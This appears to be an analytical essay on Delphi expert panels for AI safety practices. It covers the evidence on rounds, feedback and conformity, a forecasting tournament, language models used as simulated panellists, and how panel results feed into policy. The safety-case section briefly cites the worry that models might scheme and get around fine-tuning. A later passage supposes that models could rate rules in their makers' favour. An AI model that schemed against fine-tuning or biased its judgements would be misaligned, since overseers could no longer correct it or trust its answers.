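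Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could choose their own method were more accurate on two. When the Delphi groups later met to discuss some of their forecasts, most of those forecasts got worse. The other groups' forecasts mostly improved after a meeting. Together, these studies give little reason to hold a meeting after a Delphi if the goal is an accurate estimate. A meeting may still be useful for other purposes, such as agreeing on what an item means.

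### The Rowe and Wright counts

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments published by then, which compared the final answers of Delphi groups with the average of people's independent answers and with the answers reached in ordinary meetings.

| Alternative | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
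| Ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

In one study, Delphi groups did better than meetings on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured methods.

The count of 12 to two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. According to Rowe and Wright's later account, only five of the 12 studies found a significant increase in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount too small to be statistically significant. The other two found a benefit only under certain conditions. The count supports the conclusion that rounds help more often than they harm, but it doesn't show how much they help, because it gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

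Jolson and Rossow asked computing staff and naval personnel to estimate facts inside and outside their fields. The participants' accuracy rose over the rounds on familiar subjects and fell on unfamiliar ones. An AI safety panel with a long list of practices could likewise make its answers worse if it has biologists re-rate items on corporate law. This is another reason to offer a "don't know" option.

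There is also little evidence for holding many rounds. In one study, accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough.

### Who changes their answer

A group's average improves if the people who are most wrong move the furthest. Dalkey found that "holdouts", who kept their answers, had usually been more accurate in the first round than "swingers", who changed theirs.

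Suppose ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Six holdouts average 110 and four swingers average 200, so the group's mean is 146. If the swingers move halfway to that mean, their average falls to 173 and the group's mean falls to about 135. The group has become more accurate, although its members learned only what the others thought.

The same process makes the group's estimate worse if the holdouts are the ones who are wrong. If six holdouts average 200 and four swingers average 110, the group's mean starts at 164. The swingers move halfway towards that mean, to 137, and the group's mean rises to about 175.

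In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that the most accurate people changed their answers least, which is the more favourable pattern. But people might also keep their answers because they are confident, which helps only if the confident people know more. Rowe and Wright found no link between confidence and keeping an answer, although an earlier study had found one. On an AI safety panel, someone might keep a rating because they have inside knowledge of a developer's security or because they are loyal to their employer, and nobody could tell which from the ratings alone.

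How often people change their minds is also a poor guide to whether their judgement improves. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) varied the number and diversity of opinions that people saw before they could revise a forecast. People were more likely to revise in small or large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect how much their forecasts improved.

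### Conformity without accuracy

Sackman argued that Delphi produces agreement by suggestion. Panellists know that the organisers will publish the median as the group's best estimate, so showing it to them is like telling them the "correct" answer. Dissenters may also give in to avoid another tedious round.

Sackman compared the Delphi process to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. When people in Sherif's experiment said aloud how far the light had moved, their estimates soon converged, even though it had not moved.

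Sackman's other main example was a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. Some received the correct figures for earlier years. Others predicted once without any figures and again after seeing figures that were five times too high.

| Information | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 |
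| False figures | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The misled people agreed slightly more closely than the correctly informed ones, relative to the size of their estimates. This shows that agreement does not prove accuracy. It is weaker evidence of peer pressure, because McGregor gave people what looked like data, which they could reasonably trust, rather than other people's opinions.

Sackman also thought that Delphi encouraged snap answers to vague questions. As a panellist in a study for Bell Canada, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or one every 19 seconds, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey of AGI labs worked at a similar pace, typically 13 to 22 seconds per statement. Dalkey found that errors on almanac questions were lowest at about 30 seconds, with no benefit from allowing a minute or two. He warned against applying this to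 more complex estimates, and a question such as whether to ban the publication of model weights surely needs more time than these respondents spent.

Woudenberg's 1991 review also argued that agreement in a Delphi may come from pressure to conform and does not show that the panel is accurate. Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) still listed the lack of a full evaluation among the main criticisms of the method.

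Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that panellists still feel some pressure to agree even when they are anonymous. For instance, they may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to that person's knowledge. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a laboratory experiment with a variant of Delphi, even though the participants saw only a summary of the group's answers.

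#### The defenders' reply

Dalkey's experiments partly counter the criticism that panellists merely conform. In Sherif's dark-room experiment there was no real movement to estimate, so convergence could not bring people closer to the truth. Dalkey's questions had true answers, and the medians moved towards them more often than away. But his data also support Sackman's view that the median itself strongly influences people's answers. Conformity and learning probably both brought the answers closer together, and conformity had the larger effect.

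Rowe and Wright defend Delphi by arguing that the experiments tested a poor version of it. In their view, a proper Delphi has experts work on a meaningful problem and exchange their reasons, but researchers usually recruited students, asked them trivia questions and showed them only an average of the group's answers.

This is a good reason not to abandon Delphi over a few poor laboratory results. However, it also weakens the evidence for Delphi, since most of the 12 favourable studies used similar simplifications. Laboratory meetings are artificial too. Members of a real committee care about the outcome and often know whose judgement to trust, so their meetings might produce better judgements than meetings between students.

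### Numbers or reasons

If conformity is the main danger, showing panellists reasons instead of an average might help. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave one group averages, another written reasons without averages, and a third no feedback. The group that saw reasons improved the most. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other groups' larger changes did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

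An organiser who chose between averages and reasons as feedback by counting how many panellists changed their minds would have chosen the wrong one. Reasons give panellists something to check, which they don't get from learning that their answer is far from the average.

Rowe and Wright also cite a 1974 experiment by Best, in which showing participants averages with reasons sometimes led to more accurate answers than showing them averages alone. In one of Dalkey's experiments, students whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group's answers wrote down their reasons, and the organisers summarised these for the whole group. The group did not become more accurate than one that saw only numbers.

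The reasons themselves may explain the difference. A student guessing how many telephones Africa had in 1965 probably has little useful evidence to share, and Dalkey noted that his feedback consisted of further opinions rather than hard information, which he thought might well have a different effect. Rowe and Wright also tentatively recommend collecting reasons from every panellist, not only those with extreme answers, because people can reach the same number for different reasons.

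For AI safety practices, the best approach is probably to show panellists each other's reasons, with any supporting evidence, before showing the group's ratings. Panellists could re-rate the item after seeing the reasons and again after seeing the ratings. Most of the change in the second re-rating would come from learning what the majority thought, although some panellists might still be thinking about the reasons.

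### Facts and values in a safety practice

These experiments used almanac questions, which have correct answers, so their results apply only to the factual part of a "should" rating. Rounds can make a prediction about what audits achieve more accurate, but there is no agreed way to tell whether they have improved the value judgement in the rating.

In this invented example, two panellists consider an audit that would delay a model's release by four weeks. Each estimates how many percentage points the audit would cut from the probability of a serious accident. They also decide how long a delay they would accept for each point cut.

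| | Panellist A | Panellist B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reduction, round 1 | 4 points | 1 point |
| Estimated reduction, round 2 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Acceptable delay per point | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Total acceptable delay, round 1 | 12 weeks | 1 week |
| Total acceptable delay, round 2 | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Supports the audit in both rounds | Yes | No |

The feedback fully resolved their disagreement about the facts but did not change their answers to the "should" question. An organiser who asked only that question would conclude that the second round had achieved nothing. If B had switched to "yes" because most of the panel supported audits, the organiser would have recorded more agreement even though nobody had learned more about audits.

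Arguments can also give people good reason to change their values. A panellist who had thought only about large companies might become less willing to accept delays after learning that delays would bankrupt small ones. But researchers cannot score that change for accuracy, as they can an estimate of the number of telephones in Africa.

Dalkey proposed three indirect tests for value judgements. People's answers should form a reasonable pattern instead of scattering at random, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. He also mentioned some evidence that purely personal value judgements converge very little. These tests could show that a panel's answers are not arbitrary, but not that they are right. The reports in Sherif's dark room would have passed the convergence test, and two panels recruited from the same professional network could agree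 because they share blind spots.

Some factual questions are also easier to check than others. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that expertise is more useful for estimating present conditions than for predicting change. A panel may therefore be better at estimating how many faults auditors find today than at predicting whether compulsory audits will prevent a catastrophe in ten years.

Researchers could repeat Dalkey's experiment with questions that matter for AI safety. They could hide 20 faults in a test model, commission an audit and keep the result secret. Panellists would then estimate how many faults the auditors found and how many weeks the audit took. One randomly assigned group would see the others' numbers before answering again, a second would see their reasons, and a third would see nothing. With enough questions, the researchers could learn which kind of feedback helps AI experts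 judge the effects of a practice. They would still have to ask whether those effects are worth the cost.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether longer discussion could settle disagreements about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. As in a Delphi panel, they were asked to revise their forecasts after reading other people's reasons, but unlike in a standard Delphi panel, they also debated with each other.

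*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-term threat from AI. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

Dalkey's students converged after seeing a few numbers, perhaps because they had no reason to defend a guess about telephones. Many of the tournament's participants probably had firm views about AI before it began, and no outcome was going to prove them wrong within four months. Organisers of a panel on safety practices should therefore not expect another round to settle a dispute about catastrophic risk. The tournament also shows that feedback does not always make people with strong opinions conform.

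By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
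| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from the superforecasters. But the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was larger. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

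Pooling the forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. Organisers who ask a panel for forecasts have good reason to compare them with simple rules like these, because extending a trend line takes much less work than running three rounds of questionnaires.

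The scores do not settle the dispute about long-term risk, because people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential threats than those who did badly. With only 38 questions, the scores may also be a poor measure of forecasting skill. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. Until there is better evidence, organisers have no good reason to give extra weight to good short-term forecasters' estimates of long-term risk.

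## Language models as panellists and assistants

A human Delphi panel takes months, but a language model can fill in the same questionnaire in minutes. Some researchers have therefore replaced the experts with models, an approach that depends on the models giving good answers. Others keep a human panel and use models to summarise evidence, group comments or reword items, which has to be done without changing what the experts meant.

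### Scalable Delphi

In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz published Scalable Delphi, a procedure in which language models play every role. It estimates quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the probability that a ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds.

1. The organiser writes the question and collects the evidence that every panellist will see.
2. The organiser gives each copy of the model a persona. The cybersecurity panel had five, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer.
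3. Each copy gives an estimate with reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
4. A model acting as mediator summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
5. Each copy reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The organiser combines the final estimates, for example by taking the mean or median.

Repeating a human study of ransomware this way took a panel built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about 11 minutes and cost $11.

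To test the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used similar questions with known answers, drawn from three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents handle cybersecurity tasks. For each question, they hid one score and asked a panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true scores | Average error (percentage points) | Error of a simple average |
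|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The panels did well because they had some information about the agents. Hiding the names of the agents and the benchmark lowered the correlation to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Memorised scores do not seem to explain the panels' success, since the models were off by 13 to 19 points when recalling the Cybench scores without seeing any others.

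These tests used a single round, so they show that the models can make good estimates but not that feedback improves those estimates. Filling a gap in a table of scores is also much easier than predicting what a new safety practice would achieve. The panels were overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies over two rounds. In one of these studies, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop malware with a model's help, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of the first human panel on average, and the Opus panel within 12.8. The two human panels were further apart than this, so matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

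The models did worse on open-ended questions. When asked how many attackers would be active if those attackers had the most capable model, the human experts gave a median of 30, the GPT-5.1 panel gave 27 and the Opus panel gave 175. In a study of sea-level rise, both simulated panels estimated the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under strong warming to be about half the human median.

### A simulated panel for safety cases

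A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses a simulated panel to estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the argument is to be correct, so that developers can decide which to address first.

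The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. They gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least, although a stable estimate can still be wrong.

The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened better than the human forecasters' did. The panel's estimates for seven of the eight doubts were then between 62 and 73 per cent. The exception was the worry that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19 per cent. The model's training data did not include later research on scheming.

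Ten repeats of each estimate usually gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues see this reproducibility as an advantage, but rerunning a model also reproduces its mistakes. The estimates are also too imprecise for some of the decisions a safety case must support. For 95 per cent confidence in an argument with seven independent parts, each part needs about 99.3 per cent, because

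0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A panel whose answers vary by several percentage points cannot distinguish 99.3 per cent from 95 per cent, but it may still help a developer rank a list of doubts.

### Many personas, one model

Averaging cancels errors only when panellists make different ones. Suppose the errors of *k* panellists are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is *r*. Their mean is then as accurate as the mean of

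*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent panellists. If *r* were 0.8, a panel of 50 would be worth 1.24 independent panellists and a panel of five would be worth 1.19. Adding 45 personas would achieve almost nothing.

Nobody has measured *r* for a panel on safety practices, but the ransomware study suggests that personas add little. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Feedback reduced the difference between personas to 0.5 points, but the difference between models only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between models.

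Human experts also share errors, because they read the same papers and belong to the same networks, but they have had different experiences, many of which nobody has written down. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) points out that the organisers of a simulated panel create its experts instead of recruiting them. The panel will therefore lack a sceptic unless the organisers remember to include one.

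Agreement on a simulated panel can therefore mean very little. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology. They asked three models available in mid-2024 each question five times, without any feedback, and treated each model's five answers as a panel. The human experts had reached consensus on 78 per cent of the questions, and the models reached it on 83 to 100 per cent.

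At its least random setting, Meta's Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, including the 39 that had divided the experts. Yet its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46 per cent of the questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues rightly warn that such agreement reflects the model's internal consistency and is not evidence that its answers are valid. If a model rated a list of safety practices, the same consistency could make a contested practice look settled.

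Feedback can also eliminate a correct minority view. The ransomware study gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid, and stated that 30 per cent of victims paid. The organisers wanted the first figure adjusted for the help attackers would get from AI. In each simulated panel, four of the five copies instead started from the average over all victims:

0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

The fifth copy on the Opus panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The fifth copy cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and explained what mistake the others had probably made.

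Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. All the estimates for the least capable AI were then within 6 per cent of $550,000. With a human panel, they would have had to reconvene the experts to do this, so a simulated panel is useful for finding confusing questions before real experts see them.

### The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi

Speed and Metwally kept the human experts in their Human–AI Hybrid Delphi of August 2025 and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarised published evidence, helped a human facilitator write the items and rated them as an extra respondent. Panels of six senior experts on endurance or strength training rated the same items and justified every rating. The facilitator then put each item into one of four classes. The table illustrates these classes with invented results on third-party audits.

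| Class | Rule | Example with six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% lean the same way, for shared reasons | Five want audits because developers miss faults in their own models |
| Conditional | Ratings vary, but the reasons point to a common condition | Three rate audits high and three low, but all would want them for models with dangerous capabilities |
| Operational | 67–74% lean the same way, and the rest have minor reservations | Four want audits, and two have slight worries about delay |
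| Divergent | Neither the ratings nor the reasons fit together | Three think audits find faults, and three think they give false reassurance |

The conditional class keeps information that a percentage threshold would discard. It was the largest class in the strength-training study, with 94 of the 159 items. But it has no minimum level of agreement, and a single facilitator decided whether the experts' reasons were compatible. The study had only one round, so the experts never rated the conditions. An AI safety panel could write each condition into a new item and ask every panellist to rate it.

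The evidence that Gemini can match experts is mixed. Speed and Metwally asked it to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert groups using only older sources. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 items (95 per cent), but their discussion gives the figure as 84 per cent of 32 items. Gemini may also have been trained on the published conclusions, and restricting its sources could not undo that.

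A comparison with six newly recruited sleep specialists is more convincing. Gemini leaned the same way as most of them on 19 of 20 items about insomnia. On the other item, it endorsed a newer type of sleeping drug without reservation, while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. It also gave no reasons based on practical experience or on how hard a recommendation would be to carry out. In AI safety, such reasons might come from someone who has tried to audit a developer that withheld access. Google funded the study, employed both researchers and made Gemini, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

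### Grouping suggestions by machine

Merging suggestions by hand is slow, and software can save time. Martin, Beecham and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing human vs. machine-assisted analysis to develop a new approach*, studied 5,196 free-text answers from anaesthetists about cardiac arrests during surgery. Three researchers spent six months coding the answers. Commercial software, with people correcting its work on about a tenth of the answers, was much faster and reproduced the researchers' themes with good accuracy. But the researchers needed an "ambiguous" category for answers that mixed praise with complaint, and the software could not add one.

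Current language models can invent their own categories, but these differ between models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. When the models invented their own categories, all four agreed on only 1.4 per cent of the comments. With a fixed list of 17 categories from human experts, they agreed on 29.9 per cent. The models were right more than 90 per cent of the time about whether a comment supported the rule, but they chose the correct category from the fixed list only 41 to 70 per cent of the time.

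One convenience-store worker objected that the rule would make perishable food go to waste. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment as a burden on small stores, Gemini as inventory waste, and the other two models as an impact on small businesses. All of these labels are reasonable, but an organiser who used Gemini's might group the comment with others about waste and never record the worry about small shops.

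People disagree about grouping as well. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two people rated the coherence of machine-made groups of claims, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. Exact agreement is therefore too strict a test for a model. Models can also miss whole topics, which is a more serious problem. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) reports that two versions of GPT-4o both missed a third of the themes that human researchers found. The researchers' themes dealt more with distress and personal context, and the models' themes more with systems and procedures.

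These studies mostly tested sorting by theme, where mistakes do less harm than in merging, because a suggestion under the wrong heading stays on the list while a wrongly merged one disappears. Organisers would be sensible to have several models propose mergers and to send every disagreement to a person. They should also allow suggestions to stand alone, as *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* (2026) does with customers' ideas that fit no group. Models can agree on a wrong merger, so the people who made the suggestions should still check the list.

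### Rewording items and summarising reasons

Models can also revise items that fail in the first round. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 50 panellists into two groups, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines. People revised the failed statements for one group. For the other, a language model drafted revisions from the panellists' comments and supporting documents, and two people checked the drafts.

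| Reviser | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Share of failed statements rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 26 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Model, with human checks | 13 | 24 | 11 of 15 (73%) |

Nello and colleagues conclude that the model rescued a greater proportion of the failed statements, but the proportions were almost equal, and the model's group just had more failed statements to rescue. No group re-rated the original wording, so the study cannot show how much the revisions helped. A statement can also gain support by becoming weaker. The researchers did not measure how much time the model saved.

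Summaries need similar checks, because a model may leave out an objection that only one person raised. The 272-expert risk panel used a language model to summarise comments but let panellists read the originals too. Organisers could also ask each panellist whether the summary includes their main reason.

### Who made the model, and who should decide

Most capable language models come from companies that would be affected by rules for AI developers. A company's training choices could make its model rate such rules too harshly or too favourably, even unintentionally. Pantanowitz and colleagues found that models' answers can be more or less optimistic about AI than experts' answers. Llama 3 on its least random setting gave higher median ratings than the experts on 49 per cent of the questions, while GPT-4o on its most random setting gave lower median ratings on 42 per cent. None of these studies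 tested whether models are biased towards their makers, so these differences are not evidence of such bias.

Organisers could test a model for bias towards its maker by describing the same rule twice, once as a burden on the maker and once as a burden on a rival. Using models from several companies would help to reveal a bias specific to one company, but not a bias that all AI developers share. Human panels have conflicts of interest too, but they can include people who have never worked for an AI developer.

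Who made a model matters less when someone can check its answer. If a model predicts that an outside auditor will find eight faults, the audit will show whether it was right, but it cannot settle whether finding those faults is worth a four-week delay. A regulator that imposes the delay has to justify it to the people it affects. It can point to human panellists who gave their reasons and can answer questions about them, whereas fifty copies of a model have no comparable responsibility to anyone.

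Language models could give a human panel estimates of costs and effects. It would be best to show these after the first round, so that they do not influence the panellists' initial ratings, and to include the model's name and its record on similar questions. The panellists could then revise their ratings if they wished, and only human ratings should count towards the consensus rule.

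## Use of panel results in policy and company frameworks

A panel's ratings can change what AI developers do only if a company, a standards body or a government uses them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* sets out a simple route from practice to law:

1. Companies experiment with different practices.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on these best practices.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

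Schuett and colleagues mainly wanted their 2023 survey to support the second step, although they noted that the steps often run in parallel. They also hoped it would inform the EU's AI Act, planned UK rules, and efforts to adapt a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework to general-purpose AI.

It is hard to tell whether a survey influenced a policy. A citation shows that the drafters knew about the survey, but they may have added it to support a decision they had already made. Finding the same practice in the survey and the policy is even weaker evidence, because the drafters could have taken it from a company or another paper. The best evidence would be a record that a survey result changed the text, such as a drafter's note explaining that a practice was included because of the survey.

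### The route in practice

Tests for dangerous capabilities followed the first part of the route fairly closely. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test the model for risky abilities such as long-term planning. Nearly all the survey's respondents then agreed that labs should run such tests, and in October the UK Government included them in a list of practices for frontier developers. But the practice could have reached the government without the survey, because ARC was already developing a standard for these tests and also helped the government with its list.

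The later steps have not happened in the expected order. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, a year before it had a code detailing what developers of the most powerful models should do. California relied on the companies' own documents. Its SB 53 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

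Enforcing a company's own promises may encourage it to promise less. Participants in the 2023 workshop similarly worried that plaintiffs could use labs' risk disclosures to sue them. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes a violation hard to prove.

Laws also lead companies to write new documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the AI Act. The company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that can go beyond legal requirements.

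Companies sometimes declare best practices themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the safety documentation that developers should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI called these "best practices" and said they reflected what it had learned so far. A Delphi panel could test whether people outside the company agree and whether smaller developers could follow the guidelines.

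### The UK's list of practices

The UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, less than six months after the survey closed. Its nine sections cover topics such as testing models, securing their weights and preventing misuse. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, several companies published their own policies on the same day, at the government's request.

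None of the list's seven footnotes cites the 2023 survey. One cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper led by Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote that survey. The survey by Uuk and colleagues came out a year later, so it could not have influenced the list.

Many of the practices nevertheless match the survey's statements.

| Survey statement | Mean, from −2 to 2 | UK list |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Assess risks before developing and deploying new models |
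| Commission third-party audits | 1.8 | Let independent evaluators test models, especially before deployment |
| Pause if a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a risk threshold without the agreed safeguards |
| Check customers' identities | 1.4 | Use stricter checks where the risk is higher |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 | Give the government details of a model before training it |

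The UK list describes pausing more clearly than the survey does, because it requires a developer to decide in advance which results would trigger a pause and which safeguards would allow work to continue. The list also suggests telling the government, before training begins, about a model's computing power and training data, much as one survey respondent had proposed.

But the government traced six of the list's nine sections to another source, the commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023. The list also covers ways to identify AI-generated material, a topic that appears in neither the survey's 50 statements nor its 50 suggestions.

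The list's acknowledgements are the closest thing to a record of influence. The government thanked GovAI, the organisation behind the survey, along with RAND, ARC and several others, for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. GovAI's staff could easily have passed on what they learned from the survey. However, the acknowledgements do not show which practices GovAI suggested or whether the survey's ratings affected any of them.

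### How the EU drafted its code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on them in writing and in meetings, and released the final version in July 2025.

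Like a Delphi, this process had several rounds and let participants respond to revised text, but it differed in most other ways.

| | EU Code | Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Stakeholders, many of them representing organisations | Selected experts, answering for themselves |
| Material | A draft of the whole text | Separate items |
| Response | Comments and proposed changes | Private ratings, with reasons |
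| Feedback | A new draft | The group's ratings and reasons |
| Decision | The drafters choose the wording | A consensus rule, if the panel has one |

The drafters had to combine comments that a Delphi panel would have rated separately. Suppose 40 organisations want compulsory audits before every release and 40 want no audits at all. The drafters might settle on audits for only the riskiest models, which could be a sensible compromise or satisfy nobody. A Delphi panel would rate all three options, so readers could see how much support the compromise had.

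Drafters can make sure that the parts of a code fit together, whereas a panel rating items separately may approve two that conflict. Comments from companies are also useful because the companies will have to carry out the rules. A policy Delphi could examine the most disputed measures before the drafters choose the wording, much as Turoff proposed for committees.

Under the Code, signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that some of the Code's provisions resemble their own criteria, many of which include practices from the 2023 survey. This resemblance is not evidence that the drafters used the survey. Uuk and colleagues published their survey while the experts were drafting the Code, and it covered risks drawn from the AI Act, so it could have been useful to them, but the timing does not show that they relied on it.

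### US federal documents and the 272-expert panel

Researchers can also use a panel's ratings to look for gaps in existing policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) compared 684 federal documents on AI with the MIT-led panel's ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to 24 risks. The documents included laws, proposed bills, executive orders and agency guidance.

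A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each document by the risks and sectors it mentioned and by how much detail it gave. Coverage of a sector counted as detailed if the document clearly described rules or controls, typically in several sentences.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of these with detailed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
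| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |

Finance had the largest gap between how much it concerned experts and how often documents mentioned it. Experts gave it a median vulnerability rating of 5 out of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20 per cent of the documents that discussed fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also mentioned finance. Documents gave public administration far more attention, although the experts considered it less vulnerable to most risks.

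Hung and colleagues measured the gap for each sector and risk as

gap = (*v* − 1) ÷ 4 − *s*

where *v* is the vulnerability rating from 1 to 5 and *s* is the share of documents on the risk that mention the sector. With a rating of 5, the gap for finance and fraud would be

(5 − 1) ÷ 4 − 0.20 = 0.80

The size of this gap means little by itself, because the formula compares a sector's rating with the share of documents that mention it, and these measure different things. Even a sector rated only 3 would have a gap unless at least half the documents on the risk mentioned it. Most documents cover only a few sectors, so nearly every sector appears neglected. Hung and colleagues therefore recommend using the results only to rank sectors.

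To get one score per sector, they squared the 24 gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector with far too much coverage can receive the same score as one with far too little. The individual gaps are therefore worth checking before concluding that a sector needs more rules.

The dataset also omits most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and banks already have to follow many such laws. It counts a proposed bill the same as a major executive order. The results are a good reason to check whether existing banking rules cover AI-enabled fraud, but they do not show that the rules do not cover it.

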